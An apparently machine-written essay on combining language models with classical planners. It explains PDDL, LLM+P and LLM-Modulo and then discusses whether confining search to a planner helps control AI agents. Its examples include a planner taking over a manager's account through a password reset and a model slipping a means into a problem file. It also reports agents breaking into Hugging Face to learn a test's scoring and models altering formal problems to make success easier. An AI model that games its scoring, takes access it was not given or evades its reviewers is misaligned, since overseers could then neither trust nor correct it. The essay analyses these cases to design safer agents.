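STRIPS separated theorem proving from the search through states. A theorem prover answered questions about one state at a time, such as whether the goal held or which actions were applicable. Another part of the program computed the next state without logical deduction, by deleting some facts and adding others. The two sets in Bylander's formula come from these deletions and additions.

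STRIPS chose actions by looking for differences between the current state and the goal, a strategy from an earlier program called GPS. In the locked room example, the cup is still inside, and fetching it would remove this difference. Fetching the cup requires an open door, so opening the door becomes the next goal. In a later retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson call the combination of search and theorem proving the centerpiece of the design. The search procedure implements the principle that one should take the means to one's ends, but no sentence in STRIPS states it.

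### What a PDDL file leaves out

The two files in a PDDL task describe states and actions but contain no instructions. The line `(:goal (on blue red))` specifies a condition on states without directing anyone to bring it about.

Programs can therefore use the same files for different purposes. A planner looks for actions that make the goal true. VAL tests a plan it is given. The *Planetarium* program compares the goals of two problem files without looking for a plan. A program could also look for ways to prevent the goal and still read the file correctly.

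Adding an instruction to the file would not change the plan. For example, the designer could declare a fact `(pursue-the-goal)` and list it in the initial state, but a planner does not interpret the name, and no action requires or changes the fact.

In direct planning, by contrast, the prompt usually contains an instruction, such as "move the blocks so that blue is on red". But the model acts on it because of its training. If the model ignored this instruction, it might also ignore a second one telling it to follow instructions.

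### A replacement test

If the principle isn't written down anywhere, one has to look at what each component does. A component has a part in choosing the means if replacing it with another that does the same job correctly, while keeping everything else the same, can change the chosen actions. This test is a new proposal and does not come from the studies discussed above.

The replacement must be correct because almost any faulty component would change the result. For instance, a formalizer that writes the wrong goal will lead to a different plan, but only because the planner is then working on a different task. The test problem also needs more than one solution, because with the two blocks, every planner that avoids unnecessary steps returns the same four actions.

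| Design | Replace the language model | Replace the planner, search program or verifier | What chooses the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | plan can change | there is none to replace | the language model |
| LLM+P | same choice of plans, if the problem files are equivalent | plan can change | the planner |
| Model-written domain file | plan can change, because two accurate files may list different actions | plan can change | the planner, among actions that the language model describes |
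| LLM-Modulo | plan can change | same plan, if the feedback is the same | the language model |
| Model-written search code | plan can change if the new model writes new code, but not if the code stays | plan can change | the search program, partly guided by the model's code |
| Optional planning tool | plan can change | plan can change only if the model calls the planner | the planner or the language model, depending on the run |

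#### LLM+P and LLM-Modulo at the locked door

The locked room is a good test problem because the robot can get the cup either by using the key or by forcing the door. Under LLM+P, the planner receives the two PDDL files and must choose between these methods. Breadth-first search returns the two-step plan that breaks the door. A depth-first planner keeps extending one sequence of actions as long as it reaches new states. If it tries the actions in the order of the domain file, it opens the box, takes the key, unlocks the door and fetches the cup.

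Both planners are sound and complete here. Given the same files and the same goal, only one of them produces a plan that breaks the door, so the choice of means must take place in the planner.

Liu and colleagues made a similar replacement when they ran two configurations of Fast Downward on GPT-4's files. In Barman, only LAMA solved every task, so the choice of planner often determined whether the user got a plan.

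Replacing GPT-4 with another formalizer makes much less difference if the new problem file is equivalent to the old one, because the same plans are valid and the planner chooses among them as before. A small exception is that the order in which a file lists things can affect which valid plan some planners find first, even though that order has no meaning in PDDL. If the domain file listed `force-door` first, the depth-first planner would force the door, then open the box and take the now useless key before fetching the cup.

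Under LLM-Modulo, the result depends on which plan the language model proposes. Whether the plan uses the key or forces the door, VAL accepts it and the loop ends. Any other correct verifier would also accept both plans. Nothing in the PDDL files favours the key, so if the robot uses it, the preference came from the language model.

The two designs differ mainly in which component chooses the means. In LLM+P, the planner chooses them, and the language model has no part in the choice after it writes the problem file. In LLM-Modulo, the language model chooses them, and the verifier limits the choice only by rejecting plans. For example, if the key were missing from the box, VAL would reject any plan that used it. The verifier does not compare valid plans with one another.

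#### When critics do more than refuse

Even a verifier that only rejects a plan can affect the model's next proposal. In the Blocksworld tests by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better when the feedback identified an error. Two equally accurate verifiers can therefore lead the model to different plans if one explains more.

Critics that suggest actions have more influence. If a critic replies to a faulty plan with "unlock the door, then fetch the cup" and the language model copies this into its next candidate plan, the critic has chosen those two steps, though the language model still decides whether to accept the suggestion.

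The controller that writes the new prompts can also influence the choice of means. If it writes a prompt for "a plan that doesn't use the key", it has already ruled out one of the two ways in.

#### When the language model writes part of the search

A language model that writes a heuristic affects the search without taking part in it. Suppose it writes a function that gives a high estimate to every state in which the door is open but the robot has no key. A planner that always explores the state with the lowest estimate would then fetch the key first, although neither PDDL file has changed. The planner might still force the door afterwards. Once the robot has the key, unlocking and forcing the door lead to the same state in this domain file, so the heuristic gives both the same estimate.

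Once the model has written the function, the planner doesn't call the model again, so replacing the model changes nothing. The function continues to apply the original model's preferences to every new problem. How much this matters depends on the search algorithm. If the planner guarantees a lowest-cost plan, the heuristic can affect how long the search takes and which of several lowest-cost plans it finds, but it can't make the planner return a higher-cost one.

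In Thought of Search, the model's code also determines which actions are available. If the code leaves out forcing the door, no search algorithm can find a plan that includes it.

#### What the test cannot locate

For direct planning, the test shows only that the choice takes place somewhere inside the language model, since no other component proposes actions. Two models can write different plans from the same PDDL files, as they did in the experiments by Corrêa and colleagues, but this does not reveal whether either of them searched through alternatives, followed a known strategy or recalled a similar plan. Researchers would have to examine how the model works internally to find out, because replacing whole components can't distinguish these possibilities.

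### Choices outside the planner that shape the plan

Even in LLM+P, the planner chooses only among the plans that the two files allow, based on the costs they specify. Whoever writes the files can leave the planner very little choice. This can happen at four points.

#### Which actions are described

A planner cannot use an action that is missing from the domain file. If one author lists `force-door` and another does not, both files can be accurate, since the second describes fewer of the robot's abilities. The same planner will produce a plan to break the door from the first file and a plan to use the key from the second.

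In the original LLM+P, a human expert decides which actions to list in the domain file. When a language model writes that file, how much it decides depends on its instructions. Huang and Zhang gave their models a list of the actions to include. Kambhampati and colleagues let the model suggest actions too, subject to an expert's approval.

Choosing the critics in LLM-Modulo is a similar decision. A critic that checks for damage would reject the plan that forces the door, whereas VAL accepts it. For their travel planner, Kambhampati and colleagues had the language model list the critics needed, with light human supervision. The model that proposes the itineraries therefore also helped decide what the system would check.

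#### How the goal is worded

A goal in a problem file is often a means to something else. In the nine-room building where an agent has to fetch a coin, the conservative formalizer gives the planner the goal of reaching an unexplored room. Going there is a way of finding the coin, and that choice is made before the planner starts, so the planner only works out the route.

The more finely a formalizer divides a task into intermediate goals, the fewer choices it leaves to the planner. In the extreme case, each problem file specifies a goal that takes one action to reach, so the language model does all the planning.

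Whether the planner minimises cost can matter just as much. The tidying robot in LLM+P put its bottle down halfway to the pantry because GPT-4 had included an instruction to minimise total cost. If every trip, pick-up and put-down counts as one action and the robot starts at the coffee table, that plan takes ten actions, while taking the bottle to the pantry first and then returning for the can takes seven. Without the instruction, an optimal planner that minimised the number of actions would have chosen the second plan, which GPT-4 wrote when it planned directly.

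#### How a failure is repaired

A repair loop risks specification drift, but even an accurate repair can determine which means the planner uses. Suppose the domain file lacks `force-door` because nobody thought of it, and the problem file doesn't say that the key is in the box because the language model left it out. The planner reports that no plan exists. If the model may edit both files, it could add either the missing fact, which lets the planner use the key, or the missing action, which lets it force the door.

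Both edits would make the files more accurate without changing the user's goal. But if the model adds the key, the planner can get the cup only by unlocking the door, and if it adds the action, only by forcing the door. The edit therefore determines which plan the planner finds, and comparing the goals before and after the repair would not reveal this.

#### When the planner is called

All of this assumes that the system calls the planner. In an agent with an optional planning tool, the language model usually decides whether it does. If the model decides, for example, that fetching a cup is too simple to need a planner, it chooses the means itself.

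Unless the designer prevents it, an agent that calls a planner can still choose the means itself. It can ignore the plan it gets back, carry out only part of it, or change the planner's input files and ask again until it gets a plan it prefers. Replacing the planner may then change the plans the agent receives without changing its actions.

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that much of the enthusiasm for AI agents in 2024 came from confusing acting with planning. A language model that can call external services can act, but its calls, taken together, may not bring about what the user wants. To guarantee that they will, some part of the system must search for a suitable sequence of calls or verify a proposed one, and the agent must execute that sequence.

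## Does confining the search to a planner make an agent easier to control?

In LLM+P, a planner chooses the actions and the language model only describes the task. This division could make an agent safer as well as more reliable. A common worry about capable AI agents is that they might pursue an acceptable goal by unacceptable means, such as gaining access to computers or money that nobody meant them to have. If a planner chooses all the means, people may be able to prevent this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

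1. Means-end search is what selects unwanted means.
2. In a strict hybrid, where the language model only translates and the agent carries out only the planner's plans, all means-end search runs in the planner.
3. The planner can use only the actions in the domain file, and people can read its input and output.
4. People can therefore exclude unwanted means, or catch them before the agent acts.

This discussion is reconstructed from a wider debate about AI safety, in which few of the main proposals concern planners. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses planners directly. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky) and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offer parallels, since they suggest similar divisions of work for AI in general.

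### A shortcut through the manager's account

Suppose a help desk agent has to send a client the latest sales figures. Only the manager has access to the sales database. The domain file lists five actions:

| Action | What must be true first | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the manager for access | the manager is in | the agent has access to the database |
| Reset a user's password | nothing | the agent knows that user's password |
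| Log in as a user | the agent knows that user's password | the agent has that user's access |
| Copy the figures | the agent has access to the database | the agent has the figures |
| Email the figures | the agent has the figures | the client has the figures |

If the manager is in, the shortest plan is to ask for access, copy the figures and email them. If the manager is away, the planner replaces the first step with resetting the manager's password and logging in as the manager. Help desks have good reasons to reset passwords, and logging in as a user can help them reproduce a fault, but nobody intended the agent to combine the two actions to take over the manager's account.

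In this example, people could keep control because anyone who reads the plan will see the password reset before it happens. The designer can then add a precondition that the user has asked for the reset. While the manager is away, the planner will report that no plan exists, and a person can decide what to do.

### Where unwanted means come from

The planner took over the account because access was a precondition for copying the figures. It would have done the same for any other goal that required the database. Writers on AI risk call this pattern instrumental convergence, because the same means, such as acquiring resources, can serve very different goals. Caplan (2016) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that an AI need not hate people to harm them, since they consist of atoms it could use for something else. Yudkowsky also claims that means-end reasoning can find means for any goal.

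Search can clearly lead a planner to unwanted means, as it did with the robot that forced the door. The link is less certain for language models. A model might propose logging in with the manager's account because it has seen many scripts that use an administrator's account, without comparing any alternatives. The replacement test can't show whether it compared them. Whatever the mechanism, language-model agents can choose drastic means themselves. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Judging from an August report by the evaluation organisation METR, they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

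Confining the search addresses harm that comes from the choice of means, which is an important source of harm but not the only one. The password reset also locks the manager out, a side effect that serves no purpose in the plan. A user can also give the agent a harmful goal, and *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* notes that people can misuse even a safe tool.

### A translator that can plan

A designer can restrict the language model's output to a problem file, but the model may still plan while it translates, because current models can plan without a planner. A problem file gives the model at least two ways to influence the means.

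The language model can write a means into the goal. If the user asks for the figures and the model adds "the agent is logged in as the manager" as an intermediate goal, it has already chosen to use the manager's account. The model can also get the goal right but the facts wrong. If it leaves out that the manager is in, the planner will reset the password. Comparing only the goal with the user's request would not reveal this error.

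The studies by Kim and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this risk. In both, models sometimes changed the formal problem in a way that made success easier. Neither study shows a model steering a planner towards a particular means, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Drexler suggests one way to reduce the risk. He argues that, under suitable training pressure, a system trained with access to an efficient external resource will not itself develop the ability that resource provides. Training favours systems that don't spend capacity on work another component already does. The system would then have to call the external component to use that ability, so people could see when it did.

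This might work for a small formalizer that always had a planner available during training, and so never had a reason to learn to plan. But the general-purpose models in most LLM+P experiments could already plan to some extent before they were connected to a planner, and removing that ability is a different problem.

Another remedy is to limit what the translator controls. Drexler points out that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it communicates. At the help desk, a conventional program could read the manager's calendar and write that part of the initial state. The language model then could not misreport whether the manager is in. It would still write the goal, which is usually short enough for a person to check.

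#### Dividing the work without limiting the models

In a 2023 essay, Drexler defends dividing an agent's work into separate roles, an arrangement he calls an open agency. He contrasts it with a single agent that sets its own goals, plans in secret and acts. In an open agency, people prompt generative models with goals, and the models propose various plans. Independent critics help people choose among the plans, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small steps with limited time and money. Drexler stresses that a highly capable model could fill any of these roles, so the division does not depend on keeping any component weak.

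The design resembles LLM-Modulo more than LLM+P because the models that write the proposals also choose the means, so the search is not confined to a planner. Control comes instead from separate components that evaluate the plan and from limits on whoever carries it out.

Dividing the work could also just move the difficulty to the translator, the model that writes the planner's file. The help desk file is easy to write, but a file for designing a drug or running a factory would require a deep understanding of the subject. The translator might have to work out which methods are promising before it could decide which actions to include. Much of the reasoning that people hoped to confine to the planner would then take place in the translator, and people would need some other reason to trust it.

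### What a declared action can do

A working planner cannot return an action that is missing from the domain file, because it searches only over the actions defined there. *Role Architectures* proposes similarly limiting language models to particular roles with designated inputs and actions.

The limit applies to the agent only if it also applies to the program that executes the plan. If that program has an administrator's permissions, a fault or an attack could make it take actions that are not in any domain file. Ordinary access controls can help. For example, if the program runs under an account without permission to reset passwords, it cannot reset one even if the plan includes that step.

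An action may also have uses that its declaration leaves out. Suppose the help desk file has an action for emailing a colleague, and its only listed effect is that the colleague is informed. An email that appears to come from the security team might also persuade the colleague to reveal a password. A planner could not choose the email for that purpose, because the file doesn't list that effect. A language model could, because its training data includes such tricks.

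The planner cannot plan to exploit anything the file leaves out, which is probably the best reason for letting it do the search. Its plans can still cause accidents, as when the robot forces the door.

The protection depends on how many further choices each action in the plan leaves to the language model. If the model writes the text of the email after the planner has chosen the recipient, the model can still try to obtain the password. An action called "run a script" gives even less protection, since the model could write a script that does almost anything the computer allows.

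Designers can close these gaps by making the actions narrower. The email action could send one of ten fixed messages, and "run a script" could become twenty separate actions with known effects. The agent would lose some flexibility, and the domain file would grow.

### Reading the plan before the agent acts

Karnofsky proposed in 2012 that advanced AI should work as a tool. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it did not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between two kinds of program:

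- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some measure, then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. He argues that such a program has no reason to trick the user, because nothing in it tries to bring about the recommended trip, and that it would be a category error to say it "wants" something.

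The proposal requires the calculation to be a separate step in the program. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software at the time worked this way and that more intelligent systems probably would too, though he was not highly confident. A classical planner meets the requirement because it returns a complete plan before the agent acts. An agent built around a language model often chooses one action, carries it out and then chooses the next, so there may never be a complete plan to review. Giving the search to a planner restores the separation, but people still have to use it to review the plan, since the robot in LLM+P could carry out its plan with or without asking first.

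*Tools versus agents* illustrates the benefit with a request to prevent human suffering. A tool might return one plan to kill all humans and another to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal, and no reader would approve the first.

Few bad plans are that obvious. To catch one at the help desk, a reviewer has to know that the manager did not ask for a password reset. A reviewer could also easily miss the two steps that matter in a plan with 800.

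#### How much the word "display" hides

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012 that tool AI is difficult partly because "show the user the best plan" is much simpler to say in English than to program. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict what actions will do, search for a good plan and explain the result. In LLM+P, the planner takes over only the search.

A classical plan is easier to explain than a chess program's move, because one can trace what each action contributes, whereas the reason for the move may be a tree of billions of positions. The plan includes the password reset because logging in requires the password, and it includes logging in because copying the figures requires access. A program can print this chain of reasons without a language model. The chain shows why each step helps, but not why the planner returned this plan rather than another.

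A system that designers reward for persuasive explanations might also mislead the reader. Drexler shows how this depends on what the system optimises. Suppose a plan has value V if the client follows it and no value otherwise, and the client follows it with probability p. An adviser that tries to produce results will maximise

p × V

and can do so by making the plan sound better than it is. An adviser that maximises V alone, the value if the client follows the plan, gains nothing from persuasion. With V = 10, a misleading summary that raises p from 0.5 to 0.9 increases p × V from 5 to 9, while V remains 10.

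A classical planner normally works like the adviser that maximises V. It compares plans assuming the agent will carry them out, and it has no model of the person who reviews them. But if the domain file lists approval as an effect of the agent's actions, the planner can search for ways to obtain it. Suppose "tell the manager that the client is about to leave" is an action that makes the manager grant access. The planner could include it whether or not the client is about to leave, because nothing in the file requires the statement to be true. Designers who want a person to review plans should therefore keep the reviewer out of the domain file.

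#### Readable plans without a planner

People can also read the plans of some agents that have no planner. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) discuss agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary text. They argue that this makes the agents easier to understand and align than systems that learn their goals through reinforcement learning.

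A stored English plan is easier for most people to read than PDDL, but it has no fixed meaning that the agent must follow. "Get the figures from the sales database" could mean asking the manager or using the manager's password, and the language model chooses between them when it carries out the step. In a strict hybrid, each step of the plan has to be one of the declared actions.

### When the domain file is too long to review

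A reviewer who approves a domain file once, instead of reading every plan, has to think through how its actions might combine. This is possible for the help desk's five actions, but a file with 300 actions has 44,850 pairs of actions and about 4.5 million sets of three. A reviewer could confirm that each of the 300 entries is accurate and still miss that resetting someone's password and then logging in gives the agent that person's access.

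A planner can help search for combinations of actions that lead to an unwanted outcome. The reviewer writes that outcome as a goal, for example that the agent has the manager's access, and runs the planner. Any plan it returns reveals a loophole. If a complete planner finishes its search without finding a plan, no sequence of declared actions leads to that outcome from the initial state that the reviewer tested.

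This check covers every possible plan, so it gives more assurance than reading one plan at a time. But the reviewer has to think of the unwanted outcome, and the file has to represent it. The search may also be too large to finish, and the check has to be repeated for each new initial state.

It is unclear whether people could keep a file of this size accurate. The blocks-world domain file has only four actions, so success with it is weak evidence that people could review the rules of a whole company. In Huang and Zhang's study, GPT-4o produced faulty Logistics files, which suggests that language models could not safely do this job without review, at least in 2024.

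### Could a verifier provide the same control?

Dalrymple and colleagues approach control from the checking side. They call a system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee requires three components, two of which LLM+P already has in a simple form:

| Component | In guaranteed safe AI | In LLM+P |
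|---|---|---|
| World model | describes mathematically how the system affects the world, including what is uncertain | the domain file and the initial state, with no uncertainty |
| Safety specification | describes mathematically which effects are acceptable | none, unless the designer adds one |
| Verifier | shows that the system meets the specification in the world model | a sound planner, or VAL |

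At the help desk, the designer could supply the missing safety specification by requiring that the agent never be logged in as a user who has not asked for help.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that automated planners can then serve as "self-verifying AI systems", because they generate plans that both reach the goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. They add that researchers have extended planning to probabilistic models. They also say that GPS, the program whose strategy STRIPS later adopted, was arguably the first system with separate components for the world model, the specification and the verifier.

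However, their approach doesn't require the search to run in a planner. Developers can build the main AI system in any way, even as a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a verifier approves its output. In an LLM-Modulo system, the language model could search freely, and a strict critic for the login rule would reject the password plan before the agent could carry it out, as reliably as a planner would avoid it.

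The control argument is therefore stronger than it needs to be in one respect, because people can exclude a correctly described means without confining the search. Confinement matters more for means that they failed to describe. A verifier with no description of deceptive emails will approve one from a language model, but nothing would lead a planner to propose one.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a specification often relies on a proxy, something measurable that usually goes with what people care about. Optimising for the proxy can weaken that connection, which is known as Goodhart's law. They warn that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the system it constrains is good at planning. This applies to classical planners too, since they will use any loophole in the files. A language model can also use loopholes that exist in the world but not in the files.

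#### How far the world model can be trusted

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, to err on the side of caution. To model people, they suggest listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. In the help desk file, the manager always grants access. A more cautious model would include the possibility that the manager refuses, and the verifier would have to check what the agent does next.

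They also give a simple calculation for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps that is safe in the model is safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

With ε = 0.1%, this gives 99.6% for the four-step password plan, if the specification allowed it, but only 45% for an 800-step plan. These are lower limits, and many errors would be harmless. Still, a model accurate enough for short plans may give little assurance about long ones.

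They reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI system would itself need accurate predictions to carry out a dangerous plan reliably. If it can make those predictions, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But people won't necessarily have one, because the predictions could be inside a neural network, in a form that nobody can read or turn into a domain file.

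For this reason they recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If the world stops matching the model, a backup should bring the system to a safe state, since switching it off can be dangerous, as with a moving car. The help desk agent could stop and call a person whenever an action had an unexpected result.

The paper is a position paper, so its examples show what such systems might look like but do not test the approach. Dalrymple had sketched a related design under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He now considers that draft largely superseded by Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA.

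### Why users might loosen the restriction

All these controls make the agent less capable in some situations. When the manager is away, the restricted help desk agent cannot send the figures. If this happens every week, the staff may add an action that lets the agent approve its own access, or replace the planner with a language model that can improvise. Either change would solve the problem, but the staff might not notice how much control they had given up.

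The need for speed also creates pressure to let an agent act without approval. A driver has time to choose a route in a navigation app but can't approve every change to the car's fuel mixture. Trading programs act in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. A help desk that handles a thousand requests a day would gain little from an agent that needed approval for each one.

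Drexler accepts that competition will favour direct AI control where speed is decisive, as in missile defence or financial trading. He expects people to keep control of strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher and there is usually time to consider them. He argues that an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. This prediction is reasonable for large decisions, but the help desk's requests are small and frequent, so people could lose track of how the agent gets access without ever making a strategic decision to allow it.

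Karnofsky also expected people to relax some controls. He discussed the objection that a tool might need to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had, perhaps use a predetermined set of simple, safe actions to get more, and explain to the user what else it needed. Developers could remove a human review step once it was clear that the step worked as intended. For the help desk, that might mean letting the agent copy public files without approval but still requiring a person to approve any password reset.

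Karnofsky considered the possibility that some developers would build agents to gain power before their competitors did. He thought such developers would probably ignore safety theory too, and that the appropriate response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Confining the search to a planner has the same limitation, because designers can do it only in systems they control.
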